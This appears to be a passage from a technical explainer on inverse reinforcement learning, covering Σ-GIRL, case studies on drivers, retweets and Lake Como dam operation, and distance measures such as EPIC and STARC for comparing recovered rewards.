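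$$\min_{w,\,M}\ \operatorname{vec}(\hat D - M)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} \operatorname{vec}(\hat D - M) \qquad \text{subject to } Mw = 0,\ \ w_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here vec stacks the entries of a matrix in a single column, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the estimation errors. Each estimate is an average over many trajectories, so its error is roughly normal, and the solution is the correction most likely to be right. For any given weights, the best $M$ has a closed form. Substituting it leaves

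$$\min_{w}\ (\hat D w)^\top\, \Sigma_w^{-1}\, (\hat D w),$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the combined gradient $\hat D w$. The learner therefore measures the remaining gradient relative to its own uncertainty.

Suppose the one-step controller corrects sideways and forward errors separately. The exact gradients for the error and effort features would be −0.4 and 1.6 in both directions, giving weights of (0.8, 0.2). The gradients estimated from the log match these values for sideways corrections but are −1.6 and 0.4 for forward ones. GIRL treats the two directions alike and returns (0.5, 0.5). If the forward estimates are ten times as uncertain and all the estimation errors are independent, Σ-GIRL returns about (0.80, 0.20).

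Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the expected error in the weights. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. It grows with the noise and with the number of features and policy parameters, and it is also larger when the right weights are hard to tell from others using the true gradients. The proof assumes the learner knows the true covariance, but in practice the learner has to estimate it from the same log. The minimisation can also have several local minima, unlike GIRL's.

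In a simulated two-dimensional control problem with much more noise in one dimension than in the other, Σ-GIRL recovered better weights than GIRL and relative entropy IRL. On the continuous grid with a border to avoid, 30 demonstrations were enough to recover weights almost identical to the expert's.

### Several people, or one person who changes

People who want the same thing can act differently, and their pooled recordings contain more information about the shared reward than any one person's. Σ-GIRL's objective gives the likelihood of a person's data under any set of reward weights, so people can be grouped by the reward they share. The program first computes the probability that each person belongs to each group, given the current weights. It then recalculates each group's weights from everyone's gradients, counting each person in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps.

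Ramponi and colleagues tested this on a grid with puddles. Two of the simulated experts avoided the puddles, one always starting upwards and the other downwards. Σ-GIRL could not recover the right weights from the first expert's recordings alone, but it could when it grouped the two experts together. The grouping took about 1.5 seconds with 100 demonstrations per expert, compared with 93 seconds for an older method that solves the forward problem.

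The researcher has to choose the number of groups and know who made each recording. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) addresses the harder case in which nobody knows which recordings belong together and drivers with different destinations share part of the road.

A related program handles one person whose aims change over time by dividing a long record into consecutive periods, each with its own weights. It fits weights to every possible period and then uses dynamic programming to find the best division. A record of 65 years contains 2,145 possible periods of whole years, and fitting them all is practical only because no fit requires solving the forward problem.

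### Ten drivers

In the driving study, ten people each completed 50 drives of 40 seconds on a simulated three-lane motorway, about five and a half hours between them. A low-level controller handled speed and safe distances, so the driver only chose when to change lanes. The three features penalised staying out of a free lane on the right, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front. The last also stood for speed, because the controller slows the car when it gets too close.

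The researchers cloned each driver with a small neural network and asked for four groups.

| Drivers | Free lane on the right | Lane changes | Closeness to the car in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The first three drivers kept right and overtook slow cars. The next five cared mainly about speed and rarely used the right lane. A driver with a weight of zero on lane changes may still have avoided pointless ones, since these already slow the car or take it out of the right lane. When the researchers tried more groups, the new ones had nearly the same weights as existing ones, which suggests that four groups were enough.

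A clone of one driver often predicted the others in the same group badly. The researchers conclude that cloning learns personal habits while IRL finds the shared aim. But clones would also predict badly if the drivers had been grouped wrongly, so the researchers trained a policy on each group's reward in the simulator. Under that reward, the group's own drivers scored close to the trained policy, and drivers outside the group scored worse. This did not hold for the group of five, where training failed and the policy scored worst of all.

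### Fourteen Twitter accounts

In the Twitter study, Ramponi and colleagues investigated why people retweet. They followed 14 accounts from November 2018 to January 2019 and collected 468,304 tweets from the accounts involved. The features were the popularity of a retweeted post, the number of retweets among the last ten posts seen, and a score based on the time since the last retweet.

| Accounts | Popularity | Number of retweets | Time since last retweet |
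|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The last group consisted of a bot, a company and two human resources managers. The program had not used this information, so the result is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences between the accounts, though not much with only 14 accounts.

The data have a serious gap because Twitter's records show which posts a user retweeted, but not which ones the user saw and didn't retweet. The researchers assumed that a user saw each post from a followed account with probability 0.01, so the rejected posts in the log are largely simulated. The weights on time are also hard to interpret. The researchers take the first group to want frequent retweets and the second to want infrequent ones, although both groups have a positive weight on the same score.

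### Sixty-five years at Lake Como

The third study used daily records of the level, inflow and release of water at Lake Como in northern Italy from 1946 to 2010. The dam's operator has to store snowmelt for farmers downstream to use in summer, but a full lake can flood the city of Como. The features were penalties for unmet water demand, flood risk and drought risk.

Over the whole period, the weights were 0.47 for floods, 0.34 for demand and 0.19 for drought. An earlier study had calculated the best possible trade-offs between flooding and supply, and the operator's record lay close to them, at the end that favours flood control. This is a useful outside check because the earlier study did not use IRL to calculate the trade-offs.

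The researchers then divided the record into five periods. The first two, up to 1959, showed a general preference for avoiding floods while the operator learned to run the new dam. The later weights are more distinct:

| Period | Floods | Demand | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 in total with drought | 0.06 in total with demand |
| 2003–2010 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

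The lake reached its highest recorded level in 1987, and there were extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. The weights fit this history well. But the researchers chose five periods partly because those were the easiest to interpret, and wonder why the change appears in 1989 rather than 1988.

The weight of 0.94 on floods could mean that the operator was worried about floods, or that the flood penalty barely responded to the operator's policy in those years. If a feature's total hardly depends on the policy, its gradient is close to zero, and putting all the weight on that feature satisfies the gradient condition whatever the expert wants. The researchers report that badly designed features usually lead to weights concentrated on a single feature.

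### The return to hand-built features

All three studies used hand-chosen features instead of CR-IRL's automatic ones, although some of the same researchers had developed CR-IRL. This makes sense when the aim is to explain behaviour, because a water manager can dispute a weight of 0.47 on flood risk but not a column of numbers with one entry for each recorded day. Using the same features for everyone also makes people comparable, whereas CR-IRL builds its features from each expert's own log and clone, so one driver's features don't correspond to another's. There is also less to estimate, since three weights that sum to 1 have only two free values.

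The method can find only motives that someone has listed. An unlisted motive, such as an interest in electricity generation, would distort the other weights. The researchers stress that their results depend heavily on the features, and they recommend designing these with experts in the field.

### What training a policy can and cannot test

Researchers usually test a recovered reward by training a policy on it and seeing how the policy behaves. *BiCQL-ML* reports such a test in a simulator, but nobody can run one on patients or a real lake.

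Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the test can also reject a good reward if the training goes wrong, or pass a bad one if its faults do not matter in the test environment. Failed training may explain the result for the five fast drivers. As an example of a bad reward passing, a user may prefer A to B and B to C, while the learner infers that C is better than B. The agent still goes to A, and the mistake shows only when A becomes unavailable.

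A policy trained alongside the reward is no better evidence that the reward is right. In a maze test by Gleave and colleagues, AIRL learned two rewards, and the policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

### Checks against the log

The easiest check is the size of the remaining gradient. In Σ-GIRL, with $d$ policy parameters and $q$ features, the minimum should average about $d - q + 1$ if the model is right, the clone is exact and the log is long. Economists use the same calculation to test their models. For 12 parameters and 3 features, a value near 10 is unremarkable, while a value of 100 means that something is wrong, which could be the features, the clone or the assumption that the expert is optimal. A small value is much weaker evidence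 that the reward is right, because the gradient is also zero for a constant reward and for a reward that the expert minimises.

Another check is to set aside some recorded actions and see how probable they are under the recovered reward. This usually requires solving the forward problem to find the policy that the reward implies. The check can reveal a poor feature list, but it cannot distinguish between rewards that imply the same policy, such as the docking robot's log-policy and its three normalised versions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures the match in behaviour separately from the error in the reward's parameters.

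### Ranking whole trajectories

If the log contains bad trajectories as well as good ones, a researcher can check whether the reward scores the good ones higher. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* did this for the pen and Push-T tasks, where it did not train a new policy. A trivial reward that penalises every departure from the expert can also pass this test, so passing is weak evidence about the expert's aims.

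A full ranking is more demanding. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by total reward. Without ties, the formula in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reduces to

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Take the docking robot that acts as an expert, the one that never moves and the one that switches at every step. The original reward ranks the switching robot second, while the reward with a heavy penalty for leaving the dock ranks it last. Both put the expert first, but they agree on only two pairs out of three, so the coefficient is 0.33.

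*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compares a learned reward with the true one on 500 trajectories. All of them begin in the same state, because shaping changes a trajectory's total reward by an amount that depends on its starting state. The trajectories came from successive stages of training on the true reward. This gives a good mix of quality but is possible only in a benchmark, where the true reward is known.

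The score also varies widely between tasks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the proposed method scored 0.72 on a simulated walking task, the best score among five methods. On a running task it scored 0.60, while another method scored 0.88.

### Distances that ignore shaping

When the true reward is known, it can be correlated step by step with the recovered one, as in the tests of Loop-Free IRL, but shaping can make the result meaningless. Over the docking robot's four combinations of place and command, the reward for being docked is 0, 0, 1, 1. The shaped version, which penalises wrong commands, is 0, −0.9, 0, −0.9. The correlation is zero, yet in this environment all policies rank in the same order under both rewards.

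Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC that removes shaping before making the comparison. It replaces each reward by

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. Any potential added to the reward cancels. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Identical preferences give 0 and opposite ones give 1. Unrelated rewards give 0.71.

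The robot shows how much depends on the transitions. With uniform random states and commands, the converted rewards are:

| State | Command | Reward for being docked, original wiring | Reward for being docked, crossed wiring | Penalty for wrong commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Switch | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Away | Stay | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Docked | Stay | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Docked | Switch | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

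The distance is 0 on the original transitions and 1 on those after the technician crosses the wires. EPIC can therefore detect that a reward will not transfer, but only if the comparison includes transitions missing from the original log.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reward they call Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot in the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. For each reward, the table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward on transitions from three sources, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

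| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture of both | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's transitions, Mirage looks almost perfect. A batch learner who has only demonstrations is in exactly this position.

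### Later distances and sparse records

Later distances between rewards take more account of the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, which uses a transition model to avoid comparing rewards on impossible transitions. A poor model can make different rewards look equivalent, and DARD is sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward.

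*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) developed a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. In a given environment, a small STARC distance between two rewards ensures that optimising one instead of the other can do little harm, while a large distance means that it can do substantial harm. One version replaces each reward with its advantage function under a fixed reference policy, much as CR-IRL does with the expert's policy. It then rescales both functions to the same length and measures the distance between them.

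In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for this version of STARC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale up to 2, though the estimates still ranked the five tested rewards correctly.

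*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) rescales STARC to run from 0 to 1 and places almost all pairs of rewards at a distance close to 0.5, although the formula gives 0.71 for two rewards at right angles. Either value means that the rewards are unrelated, not that one is half right.

STARC needs value functions, which are hard to estimate in large problems, and EPIC and DARD need a log that covers most transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, adds more averages to the conversion so that missing transitions distort it less. They used it to identify agents from rewards recovered by IRL, and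 rewards from the same agent came out more alike under SRRD than under EPIC. This test does not require knowing the true reward, but agents could be identified by their habits rather than their aims.

### When nobody knows the true reward

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends using distance measures to evaluate rewards offline when the data include true rewards, but records of human behaviour don't include them. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from several methods and trusting the largest cluster of similar ones. But methods that share a mistaken assumption will also produce similar rewards, so they should differ in what they assume about the expert.

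Recovered rewards can also be checked against people's judgements. Water managers who hadn't seen the recovered weights could rank past years at Lake Como by how well the operator handled them. A researcher could then compute the alignment coefficient from their ranking. Sixty-five years give 2,080 pairs, but the comparison would have to use years in which the lake began and ended at similar levels, since shaping could otherwise change how the reward ranks them.
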